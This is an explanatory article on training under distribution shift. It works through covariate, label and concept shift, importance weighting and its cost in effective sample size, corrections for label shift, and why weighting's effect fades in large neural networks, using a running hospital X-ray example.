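# Training on one distribution and testing on another: methods for closing the gap and their limits

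## What does it mean for training and test data to differ?

Machine learning fits a model to examples in the hope that it will do well on new cases. The standard theory of why this works assumes that the examples and the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning that one process produces both, with each kind of case appearing at the same rate in both. Often they don't, because the data a developer would like to train on may be scarce, expensive or impossible to get, while somewhat different data are plentiful. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and the fields concerned with training good models despite it are called domain adaptation and transfer learning.

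Suppose Hospital A has trained a model to detect pneumonia using its large archive of chest X-rays with diagnoses. Hospital B wants to use the model on its own patients.

### Loss on the source and loss on the target

Each example pairs an input $x$ (the X-ray) with a label $y$ (whether the patient had pneumonia). The plentiful training data come from the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$, which here describes how often each image–diagnosis pair occurs at hospital A. The model has to perform well on the target distribution $p_T(x,y)$, here that of hospital B.

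A loss function $\ell(h(x),y)$ puts a number on how bad the prediction of a model $h$ is when the truth is $y$. The simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, point out that this loss is hard to train on, because small adjustments to a model usually leave it unchanged and so give no hint of which way to adjust. Developers therefore train on smoother substitutes. Whatever the choice, the model has an expected loss, or risk, on each distribution:

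$$R_S(h)=\mathbb{E}_{p_S}[\ell(h(x),y)],\qquad R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{p_T}[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

Hospital B cares about $R_T$. Hospital A cannot compute even $R_S$ exactly, since it has only a finite sample of $n$ examples. Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest average loss on that sample:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

As the sample grows, the average for any given model converges to $R_S$, not $R_T$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the target risk as $R_T(h)=R_S(h)+\Delta(h)$, where $\Delta$ is the change in risk from switching distributions. More X-rays from hospital A improve the estimate of $R_S$ but provide no information about $\Delta$.

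This problem is different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. A flexible model can push its average training loss to zero by memorising the sample, and then do badly on new X-rays from the same hospital. Developers watch for this by holding back some examples as a validation set. If the average loss on those examples, called the validation loss, starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting. But a validation set from hospital A only checks how the model will do at hospital A, and a model that doesn't overfit at all can still fail at hospital B.

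### Three kinds of shift

The probability of a pair splits into factors in two ways, where $p(y\mid x)$ means the probability of $y$ given $x$:

$$p(x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)=p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

Kouw and Loog obtain the three textbook kinds of shift by letting one factor change while its partner stays put.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the distribution of labels for each input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose hospital B's patients are older than hospital A's. More of B's X-rays show enlarged hearts and old scars, but any given image is just as likely to indicate pneumonia at B as at A. This is the mildest kind of shift, because a model that had learned the rule exactly at A would need no correction at B. But a model too simple to be right everywhere fits A's common patients at the expense of its rare ones, so it makes more errors at B, where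 those kinds of patients are common.

Under **label shift**, the classes occur in different proportions, so $p(y)$ differs, but the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x\mid y)$, stays fixed. Suppose that 10% of the patients X-rayed at A have pneumonia, against 30% at B, and that a particular shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. At A, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability $0.08/(0.08+0.09)$, about 47%. At B, the probability is $0.24/(0.24+0.07)$, about 77%. The model from A will therefore underestimate the probability of pneumonia at B. The correction only has to account for the different proportion of patients with pneumonia.

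Under **concept shift**, the right answer for the same input changes. In the pure case, $p(y\mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays fixed. For example, B's radiologists might record a faint shadow as pneumonia where A's would record a clear lung. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this annotation shift and see no clear remedy without assumptions about how the two labelling policies differ. Someone may have to relabel the images. Label shift also changes $p(y\mid x)$, as the 47% and 77% show, so it makes sense to reserve the term concept shift for changes that new class proportions cannot explain.

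Disease, like annotators, can change the rule. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a US hospital that used an algorithm to raise alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. COVID patients then arrived with fevers too, which changed the link between fever and sepsis. Daily alerts rose by 43% while true sepsis cases fell, and the hospital had to retire the algorithm.

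One rule of thumb for choosing between these assumptions is to look at cause and effect. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. If a radiologist labels X-rays by looking at them, it could, so the image causes the label. If a laboratory test settles the diagnosis, editing the image changes nothing, and the disease causes the image. Either assumption can therefore suit the same archive of X-rays, depending on where its labels came from.

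The shift caused by a new scanner is harder to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences between scanners as a common source of covariate shift, whereas Castro and colleagues put them in a separate category, "acquisition shift", because the scanner alters how the patient's anatomy becomes an image. The separate category seems safer. If B's machine makes every picture paler, a patch of a given grey may be diseased tissue at B and healthy tissue at A. Then $p(y\mid x)$ changes, which covariate shift doesn't allow.

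A real move between hospitals usually involves several of these changes at once. Kouw and Loog warn that learning is then often impossible unless the two distributions are related in some other way that a method can exploit. Zhao complains that, in practice, people name the shift but never check whether the part that should be stable is stable.

### Support: does the source contain the right kinds of input?

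Even under pure covariate shift there is a further condition. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have a nonzero probability under it, and learning from the source alone needs the target's support to lie inside the source's:

$$p_T(x)>0\ \Rightarrow\ p_S(x)>0.$$

If hospital A treats only adults and hospital B has a children's ward, the condition fails because A's data include no children. Those data are compatible with any rule for reading children's chest X-rays, and adding more adult X-rays would not narrow the choice. The model will still output an answer for a child, and the answer may be right if children's lungs resemble adults' in the ways that matter, but A's data cannot confirm that they do.

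In practice, support is a matter of degree. If A has X-rayed a dozen children, the condition technically holds, but a dozen images are a poor basis for a paediatric tool. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) uses a stricter version, in which $p_S(x)$ must be at least some $\epsilon>0$ wherever the target has any probability. When the largest workable $\epsilon$ is tiny, methods that give more weight to the source examples most typical of the target become unstable, because a handful of examples must represent a whole population.

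Training data can also lack support for a combination of features, even if it covers each feature separately. Hospital A's archive may include many old patients and many with pacemakers, but no old patients with both a pacemaker and pneumonia. Checking the archive one feature at a time would not reveal this gap.

### Why a lower source loss can come with a higher target loss

Suppose that the lung tissue in an X-ray always shows whether a patient has pneumonia, at both hospitals, but that the signs are faint, so a model that relies on them gets 10% of cases wrong at both A and B. Staff at A usually X-ray their sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the picture. At A, the presence or absence of the mark matches the presence or absence of pneumonia in 95% of cases, so a model that ignores the lungs and reads the mark is wrong in only 5%.

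Training on A's data favours the mark because it gives a lower loss and is easier to learn. But staff at B use the portable machine on half of all patients, whatever their condition, so a model that relies on the mark is wrong half the time. Switching from the lungs to the mark lowers the source loss from 10% to 5% and raises the target loss from 10% to 50%. In Zhao's decomposition, $R_S$ falls by 5 points and $\Delta$ rises from 0 to 45.

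The switch would have lowered the validation loss at A, since the mark is just as informative in the held-out X-rays. The correct diagnosis for any given image is the same at both hospitals, so this is covariate shift, a supposedly mild kind of shift. A's archive contains some patients with diseased lungs and no mark, and a learner would have to use the lungs themselves to classify all of these patients correctly. If the mark had matched the diagnosis 100% of the time, A's archive would contain no such patients, and the failure would be one of support.

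*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a first-hand account of a start-up developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company could get samples from sick men through the health system, but samples from healthy men were hard to get, so it collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways besides the disease. Those differences would mostly disappear among real patients. The company asked for help, but the chapter concludes that conventional methods probably could not correct the problem.

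### How developers train current models

The same framework covers language models. A token is the unit of text that such a model reads and writes, typically a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, the model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict each token from those before it. Here $x$ is the preceding text and $y$ is the next token. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This is about 1.39 if the probability was a quarter and 0.69 if it was a half. Researchers generally use "validation loss" to mean the average of this quantity over text kept out of training.

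Pretraining produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to any particular use. Post-training covers everything developers then do to make it useful. One part is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The report gives the example of a developer training a general model further on radiological images. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives rewards for good ones and penalties for bad ones, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether code runs correctly. Some developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining,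 where they mix specialised data with general text.

Each of these stages has its own distribution, and usually none exactly matches the distribution of users' inputs. If hospital B wants a model to draft discharge letters, web text is the source and B's letters are the target. Web text contains a little of almost everything, so complete gaps in support are less of a worry than they were with A's X-rays, but the relevant text may still be a tiny fraction of the total.

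### What a practitioner may have from the target

What anyone can do about a shift depends heavily on what the target will yield in advance.

Sometimes the developer has no data from hospital B, which may be unable to share records or may not have opened yet. The developer can then gather data from several source hospitals and either train for good performance on the worst of them or look for features whose relation to the diagnosis holds at all of them. Both approaches assume that B will resemble the range of hospitals already seen. Data augmentation similarly relies on a guess about B, since it alters the training images in ways that B's scanner plausibly might. A more modest option is to detect unfamiliar X-rays and pass them to a radiologist. If an epidemiological study gives the rate of pneumonia among B's patients, the developer can use that rate to correct for label shift without any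 images from B.

With unlabelled inputs, such as B's X-rays without the diagnoses, the developer can see how $p_T(x)$ differs from $p_S(x)$. The developer can then reweight A's examples to resemble B's patients, train the model to represent images from both hospitals similarly, or use self-training, in which the model labels B's images and then learns from those guesses. Under label shift, the model's predictions on B's images can also reveal the new class proportions. Unlabelled X-rays can't reveal concept shift, because they would look the same even if B's radiologists used the opposite definition of every diagnosis.

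Even a few labelled examples from the target give the developer new options. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, treat this situation as typical of research on a rare medical condition, where data on more common conditions are plentiful. The developer can fine-tune A's model on B's examples, train on a weighted mixture of the two hospitals' data, or use B's examples to choose which of A's to keep. Reweighting becomes more general too, as Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, where they estimate weights for whole image–label pairs using only a tiny labelled sample from the target. Labels also let the developer measure $R_T$ directly, which is impossible with less access without further assumptions. But if the developer has 200 labelled X-rays from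 B, each one used for training leaves one fewer for testing whether the training worked.

With many labelled target examples, a model can be trained on the target in the ordinary way, and concept shift is much less of a problem because the model can learn the new rule from the data. The source data may still be useful as a starting point for the model, or as extra examples of patients who are rare at hospital B. But adding source data may also make performance on the target worse, which researchers call negative transfer. A hospital with enough X-rays of its own can check for this by training with and without hospital A's.

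## When does reweighting correct the difference?

Suppose hospital B has no labelled X-rays, so its model has to be trained on hospital A's archive. If the archive contains patients like B's, but too few of them, the obvious correction is to give those patients more weight during training, which is called importance weighting. Under the right conditions, the weighted average loss over A's patients estimates the loss at B, though usually much less precisely than you would expect from the size of the archive.

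### Deriving the weights

The target risk adds up the loss on every possible example, multiplied by the example's probability at B (for continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral):

$$R_T(h)=\sum_{x,y}p_T(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y).$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by $p_S(x,y)$ changes nothing, provided that $p_S(x,y)$ isn't zero:

$$R_T(h)=\sum_{x,y}p_S(x,y)\,\frac{p_T(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)}\,\ell(h(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_{p_S}[w(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y)].$$

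The fraction $w$ is the importance weight, the probability of an example under the target divided by its probability under the source. The right-hand side is an average over A's distribution, so A's archive can estimate it. Training then looks for the model with the lowest weighted average loss:

$$\hat h_w=\arg\min_h\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Under covariate shift, $p(y\mid x)$ is the same at both hospitals and cancels, which leaves $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. To estimate this ratio, the developer needs B's images but not B's diagnoses. The argument works for any loss function and any kind of model, as Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) point out in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*. Reinforcement learning also uses such ratios to learn from outputs that a different version of the model produced.

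The derivation assumes that labelling does not change, that the training distribution covers the support of the test distribution, and that the ratios between the two are known. If B's radiologists define pneumonia differently, weights based on the images alone are wrong, and B's unlabelled images may not show that reweighting has made the model worse. Weights based on image–label pairs would still be correct, but estimating them requires some labels from B, as in the work by Fang and colleagues.

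If 20% of B's patients are children and A has none, no weighting of A's patients can represent the children, so the weighted average omits their share of the loss. The weights would average 0.8 over A's distribution, whereas they would average exactly 1 if A included every kind of patient found in B.

### What the weights cost

Suppose that 90% of hospital A's X-rays come from patients under 65 and 10% from older patients, and that hospital B has the reverse. Suppose also that within each age group, patients at the two hospitals are alike. A younger patient at A then gets a weight of $0.1/0.9=1/9$, and an older one gets $0.9/0.1=9$.

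If a model misdiagnoses 5% of younger patients and 25% of older ones, its error rate at A is 7%. The weighted error rate is $0.9\times\tfrac19\times5\%+0.1\times9\times25\%=23\%$, which is its error rate at B.

That calculation uses the true error rates. With a sample of 1,000 X-rays from A, the 100 older patients carry 90% of the weight, so the estimate depends mostly on them. The effective sample size puts a number on the loss of precision. If every example's loss has the same variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

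$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(900\times\frac19+100\times9)^2}{900\times\frac1{81}+100\times81}\approx123.$$

Once reweighted, the 1,000 X-rays provide about as much information as 123 X-rays from hospital B. This figure is a rough guide, because the loss may well vary more among older patients than among younger ones.

Because the weights average 1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly $n/\mathbb{E}_{p_S}[w^2]$. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the same second moment, $\mathbb{E}_{p_S}[w^2]$, appears in guarantees about learning. For a single fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, and a largest weight of $M$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

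$$R_T(h)\le\hat R_w(h)+\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_S}[w^2]\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R_w$ is the weighted average loss on the sample. At 95% confidence, the margin for 1,000 unweighted examples is about 8 percentage points. With the weights 1/9 and 9 it is about 24. A lower bound in the same paper contains the second moment too, so a cleverer proof could not remove the dependence.

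Reweighting can work well even when the weights have no upper limit. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves with the same spread and means of 0 and 0.05. The curves are almost indistinguishable, but the weights grow without limit far from the centre. Inputs that far out are so rare that the second moment of the weights stays close to 1. In general, for two bell curves of equal spread whose means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the second moment is $e^{d^2}$. With a gap of 0.05, 1,000 weighted examples are worth about 998 unweighted ones. That number falls to 368 with a gap of 1 and 18 with a gap of 2.

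Differences in spread can be worse. Cortes and colleagues show that the second moment of the weights is infinite if the source's standard deviation is less than about 71% of the target's. For example, if both distributions are centred on 0 and the source has standard deviation 1 while the target has 10, the source covers the middle of the target, but the most extreme of $n$ source examples gets a weight of order $n^{0.99}$, so a few points determine what the model learns. In a simulation, weighted training still had an error rate near 50% after 5,000 examples when the source's spread was 0.3 times the target's, but the model learned fairly quickly when it was 0.75 times.

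### Estimating the weights

All of this assumes that the weights are correct. For two age groups, the developer can calculate them by counting the patients in each group. For whole X-ray images, the developer could estimate the training and test densities separately and divide the test density by the training density, but density estimation works badly when inputs have many dimensions.

A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell the hospitals apart. The developer pools $n_S$ images from A with $n_T$ from B, and the classifier estimates the probability $c(x)$ that an image came from B. By Bayes' rule,

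$$c(x)=\frac{n_T\,p_T(x)}{n_T\,p_T(x)+n_S\,p_S(x)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

If each hospital contributes the same number of patients, an older patient has a 90% chance of coming from B, so the formula gives the weight of 9.

The formula is exact for a perfect classifier, but it magnifies errors. Raising $c(x)$ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the weight from 99 to 999. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, object that weights from a fitted logistic regression are not guaranteed to be correct. A good classifier can be a problem too. If B's scanner makes every picture paler, the classifier may separate the hospitals almost perfectly and give nearly all of A's images a weight close to zero. Those weights would be correct, since the two sets of images hardly overlap, but they would be useless.

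Kernel mean matching does not use the classifier. It weights A's images so that the weighted averages of many features match the averages of those features at B. However, it scales poorly. The code that Lipton and colleagues tested could not handle more than about 8,000 examples.

### Correcting for new class proportions

Label shift is easier to handle because $p(x\mid y)$ cancels, which leaves $w(y)=p_T(y)/p_S(y)$, so the developer has to estimate one number per class instead of one per image. Weighting reduces the effective sample size by the same rule as before, and the second moment of the class weights enters the error bound in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019). If 10% of A's patients and 30% of B's have pneumonia, the weights are 3 for patients with pneumonia and 0.78 for the rest, and 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 690.

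The developer may not even need to retrain. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, correct the model's output probabilities directly:

$$p_T(y\mid x)=\frac{w(y)\,p_S(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}w(y')\,p_S(y'\mid x)}.$$

A's model gave a 47% probability of pneumonia for the patient whose X-ray showed a particular shadow. Multiplying 0.47 by 3 and 0.53 by 0.78, then rescaling the products to add up to 1, gives 77%, the correct probability at B.

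If nobody knows how common pneumonia is at B, the same formula can help estimate it. Saerens and colleagues start from A's proportions, correct the model's output for every image from B, and average the corrected probabilities. They use that average as the new estimate of B's proportions and repeat the procedure until the estimate settles. This is an instance of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm.

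One test of the EM correction used artificial data and a neural network trained on 500 cases from each of two classes. When the true share of one class in the test data was 10%, EM estimated it at 14.7%, and correcting with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true proportions would have given 94.0%. When the proportions had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy only slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%.

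EM relies on the model's probabilities being reasonably accurate, but Lipton and colleagues use a method that needs only the model's predicted classes. Suppose a model flags every X-ray with the shadow, which appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the rest. If a share $\pi$ of B's patients have pneumonia, the model will flag $0.8\pi+0.1(1-\pi)$ of B's images. So if it flags 31%, $\pi$ must be 30%. With more classes, this becomes a set of linear equations for the class weights, $\mu=Cw$, where $\mu_i$ is the share of B's images that the model assigns to class $i$, and $C_{ij}$ is the share of all A's images that belong to class $j$ and the model assigns to class $i$.

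The model can be biased or inaccurate, as long as $C$ is invertible. If the model flagged both groups equally often, $C$ would not be invertible and $\pi$ could not be estimated. If it barely distinguished them, the estimates would be very noisy. Noise can also produce impossible estimates. If the model happened to flag only 8% of B's images, the estimated pneumonia rate would be about −3%. A negative weight would make training increase the loss on that class, so Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

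Saerens and colleagues had already treated this method as the standard approach, and in their experiment it did somewhat worse than EM, estimating 18.1% when the true figure was 10%. Lipton and colleagues added error bounds and a demonstration with neural networks on images. They also suggest a check on the label-shift assumption. After the developer reweights A's images by class, they should resemble B's. If a large difference remains, more than the class proportions must have changed.

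### When a model is better off without weights

With plenty of data, weights matter only if the model cannot fit the correct function everywhere. Suppose the model is a straight line, the right answer is always $y=x^2$, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. The best line for the source is $2x-\tfrac23$, which has a mean squared error of 0.089 on the target. The importance weights are 0 for $x<1$ and 2 for $x>1$, and with them the best line becomes $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$. Its error on the target is 0.0056, sixteen times smaller.

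If the model includes an $x^2$ term, the true curve is the best fit on both ranges, so weighted and unweighted training both approach it. The weights only discard the data below 1, which would have helped to estimate the curve if the labels were noisy.

A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true $p(y\mid x)$, and misspecified otherwise. Tian (2024) proves in *Lecture 3* that when a model is well-specified, the true parameters minimize the expected log loss at every input. They therefore minimize it under any distribution of inputs, so reweighting the inputs cannot change which parameters are best.

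This left open whether some cleverer use of the source data might still beat ordinary training. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that for a broad class of well-specified parametric models, meaning models with a fixed number of parameters, none can do so by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With enough examples, the excess loss on the target from unweighted training is at most of order

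$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(I_T\,I_S^{-1})}{n}.$$

$I_S$ and $I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices for the source and the target. The inverse of $I_S$ measures how uncertain the parameters remain after training on the source, and $I_T$ measures how much errors in the parameters increase the loss on the target. The result doesn't require the importance weights to be bounded. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues show that ordinary training no longer has this guarantee and that weighted training is optimal in certain worst cases.

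In the portable X-ray example, a model that can use either the lungs or the mark in the corner, but not both, is misspecified, and with unweighted training at A it learns to use the mark. Patients whose mark and diagnosis disagree make up 5% of A's archive but half of B's patients, so each such patient in A's archive gets a weight of about 10. The weighted loss is then 50% for using the mark and 10% for using the lungs, so the model learns to use the lungs.

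Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so flexible that they are approximately well-specified, which is a reason to expect less from weights in large neural networks, though those networks raise further problems. But flexibility does not always make weights unnecessary. Ge and colleagues cite a result that unweighted training is provably suboptimal in one nonparametric setting. Young and Bühlmann (2026), in *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference*, find another exception when observations come in related groups, such as several X-rays of the same patient. The best weighting within the groups then depends on the target inputs, even for random forests, which average many decision trees and assume no fixed formula. Ignoring the target can make predictions arbitrarily poor.

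### Weakening the weights

Most real models are somewhat misspecified and most archives are finite, so partial weighting is often best. Clipping the weights does this by replacing any weight above a limit with the limit itself. Raising every weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting) is another option. The results for different powers on the 1,000 X-rays from A are as follows.

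| Power $\lambda$ | Weight, younger | Weight, older | Older patients' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 50% | 360 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 5.20 | 75% | 176 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 9 | 90% | 123 |

Raising the weights to the power 0.5 nearly triples the effective sample size, but the model then trains for a hospital where 50% of patients are older instead of 90%. Clipping the weights at 3 happens to give the same result as a power of 0.75, because with only two groups both methods change only the ratio between two weights. The two methods give different results when there are many different weights, because clipping changes only the largest.

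Clipping large weights is common, but Cortes and colleagues are sceptical of it. In their simulation, clipping made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of weights, which made performance worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation error. They got better results by sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into bands and giving each example the average weight of its band.

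Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, had already found that leaving the data unweighted is best when the model is correct and data are unlimited, and that partial weighting is better for moderate samples. He chose the weights with an information criterion, a formula that estimates the expected loss. Sugiyama and colleagues use cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, to choose the power to which the weights are raised. They apply the full importance weights to the held-back losses so that the test estimates performance on the target.

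In one experiment, a straight line was fitted to 150 noisy points from a curve, with the test inputs mostly further along the curve than the training inputs. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 when the power applied to the weights was chosen by weighted cross-validation and 0.356 when it was chosen by ordinary cross-validation. Choosing the power using the test data would have given 0.069.

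Picking a single power can still give poor results, since the best one varies from sample to sample. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, instead fit a model at each of several powers and average the models, using the data to determine how much each contributes. They prove that if the models are misspecified, the average does as well as the best possible mixture of them, given enough data. If the models are well specified, nearly all of the contribution shifts to those close to unweighted training, so the developer doesn't have to know which case applies. In simulations, the method often beat rules that select one power. The theory covers linear models with squared error, and it is unclear whether it extends to models like neural networks.

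### Differences that weights should ignore

Shifts in features unrelated to the diagnosis can also make the weights vary widely. Suppose that several independent features of an image each differ by one standard deviation between the hospitals. The second moments of the weights multiply, so 1,000 weighted examples are equivalent to 368 unweighted ones with one such feature and about 7 with five. If only one of the five is related to pneumonia, the other four reduce the effective sample size from 368 to about 7 without helping to correct the diagnosis.

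In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this waste. They use A's labels to learn a short summary of each image, train a classifier to tell A's summaries from B's, and then fit the final model with the resulting weights. Images with the same summary share one weight, which averages out the irrelevant variation.

Their error bounds shrink like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the summary and $\beta$ describes how smooth the underlying functions are. Without the summary, $p$, the full number of input dimensions, replaces $d$. With $\beta=1$, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data for a five-dimensional summary and about 4 million times as much for a twenty-dimensional input. Across six synthetic and real datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

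The guarantee depends on the summary keeping everything in the image that bears on the diagnosis. If it loses something, a patient at A and a patient at B with the same summary may have different chances of pneumonia, in which case the labelling changes between A and B. This is a serious worry because the summary comes from A's labels alone, so it might drop a feature that rarely matters at A but often matters at B.

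Some differences between hospitals may also have no pattern worth correcting. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, split a shift into a systematic part, such as hospital B treating older patients, and a random part, in which referral habits and other chance local factors make many small groups of patients slightly more or less common. The random part changes outcomes as well as inputs. Weights fitted to it add noise and do not correct the change in outcomes.

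Their method estimates an average outcome at the target, such as how well patients at a new hospital would respond to a treatment. It reweights for the systematic part only. For the random part, it pools predicted outcomes from both hospitals. When the shift is purely random, the difference between the two hospitals' sample averages has a variance proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_S}+\frac{1}{n_T}+\delta^2,$$

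where $\delta^2$ measures the strength of the random part. If $\delta^2$ is 0.001, two samples of 10,000 patients give a total of 0.0012. Ten times as many patients would lower it only to 0.00102.

On three real multi-site datasets, the method had lower mean squared error than the reweighting methods Jin and Rothenhäusler compared it with. It can estimate $\delta^2$ without outcomes from the target because the model assumes that random shifts disturb every variable to the same degree, relative to its variance. The developer can partly check this assumption on the inputs, but would need outcomes from B to confirm that it also holds for the outcomes.

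## Why does reweighting often do little in large neural networks?

Importance weights help when a model can't classify every training example correctly, because they determine which examples it gets wrong. A large neural network can often classify them all correctly, so the weights have much less influence. With the usual losses, their effect fades as training continues, though developers have several ways to preserve it or do without it.

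### How the effect fades

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. They multiplied the loss on one of the two classes by factors ranging from 1 down to 1/256, then measured the fraction of test images the network labelled as dogs. Early in training, this fraction depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data), the fraction had no clear relation to the weights.

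Networks trained with different weights even tended to give individual images the same label. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine runs for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on an image's label. Among runs that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed. Majority votes are steadier than single runs, so the two figures aren't quite comparable, but the weighting clearly had little effect.

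The result was similar when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, so it does not seem to depend on cats and dogs being easy to tell apart. The network could memorise the wrong labels too, which left no trade-off for the weights to settle. When they used weights to correct for label shift across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy improved early on, but the benefit then wore off.

The effect of reweighting can take a long time to fade. Developers typically fine-tuned the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but on a paraphrase-recognition task, the versions trained with the most extreme weights needed more than 100 epochs to settle. Reweighting can therefore still matter in a short training run.

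Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with three runs per setting, and the effect of weighting was gone by about epoch 230. In both studies, L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of the network's parameters, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. L2 regularisation made no difference in Vo and Truong's experiments when the training classes were imbalanced, which is when people most often use weights. They also tested covariate shift, but every network scored about 50% on a two-class task, so little can be concluded about weighting from that test.

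### Why more training removes the effect

If a model has almost no loss on any training example, it is close to optimal under every set of positive weights. Many different models fit the training data this well, so the outcome depends on which one training produces.

Suppose each X-ray gives a single number $x$, and the training set contains one healthy patient at $x=-1$ and one patient with pneumonia at $x=1$. The model computes a score $ax+b$ and predicts pneumonia if the score is positive, so its boundary is at $x=-b/a$. Any boundary between −1 and 1 classifies both patients correctly.

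The margin $m$ of an example is its score if the patient has pneumonia, and minus its score if the patient is healthy. A positive margin means a correct prediction. The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when the margin is large. With $e^{-m}$ as the loss and a weight of $w$ on the patient with pneumonia, the total is

$$e^{-(a-b)}+w\,e^{-(a+b)}.$$

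Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This loss never quite reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing. If they start at zero and the steps are small, the margins after training time $t$ (the number of steps times their size) are

$$m_{\text{healthy}}=\ln(1+2t),\qquad m_{\text{pneumonia}}=\ln(1+2wt).$$

A weight above 1 adds at most $\ln w$ to the second margin, while both margins grow without limit. The boundary depends on the difference between the margins divided by their sum, so it drifts back to 0:

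| Training time | Boundary, $w=1$ | Boundary, $w=9$ | Boundary, $w=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.70 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.16 |

The boundary at 0 is the maximum-margin solution, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Soudry and colleagues had proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this solution whenever a linear model can separate the classes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights cannot move the boundary. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the same example three times, and extra copies don't change which boundary is farthest from the nearest examples.

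A theorem in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends this to a class of nonlinear networks. Positive weights change the path of training, and perhaps which of several equally good solutions it reaches, but not the maximum-margin problem it solves in the limit.

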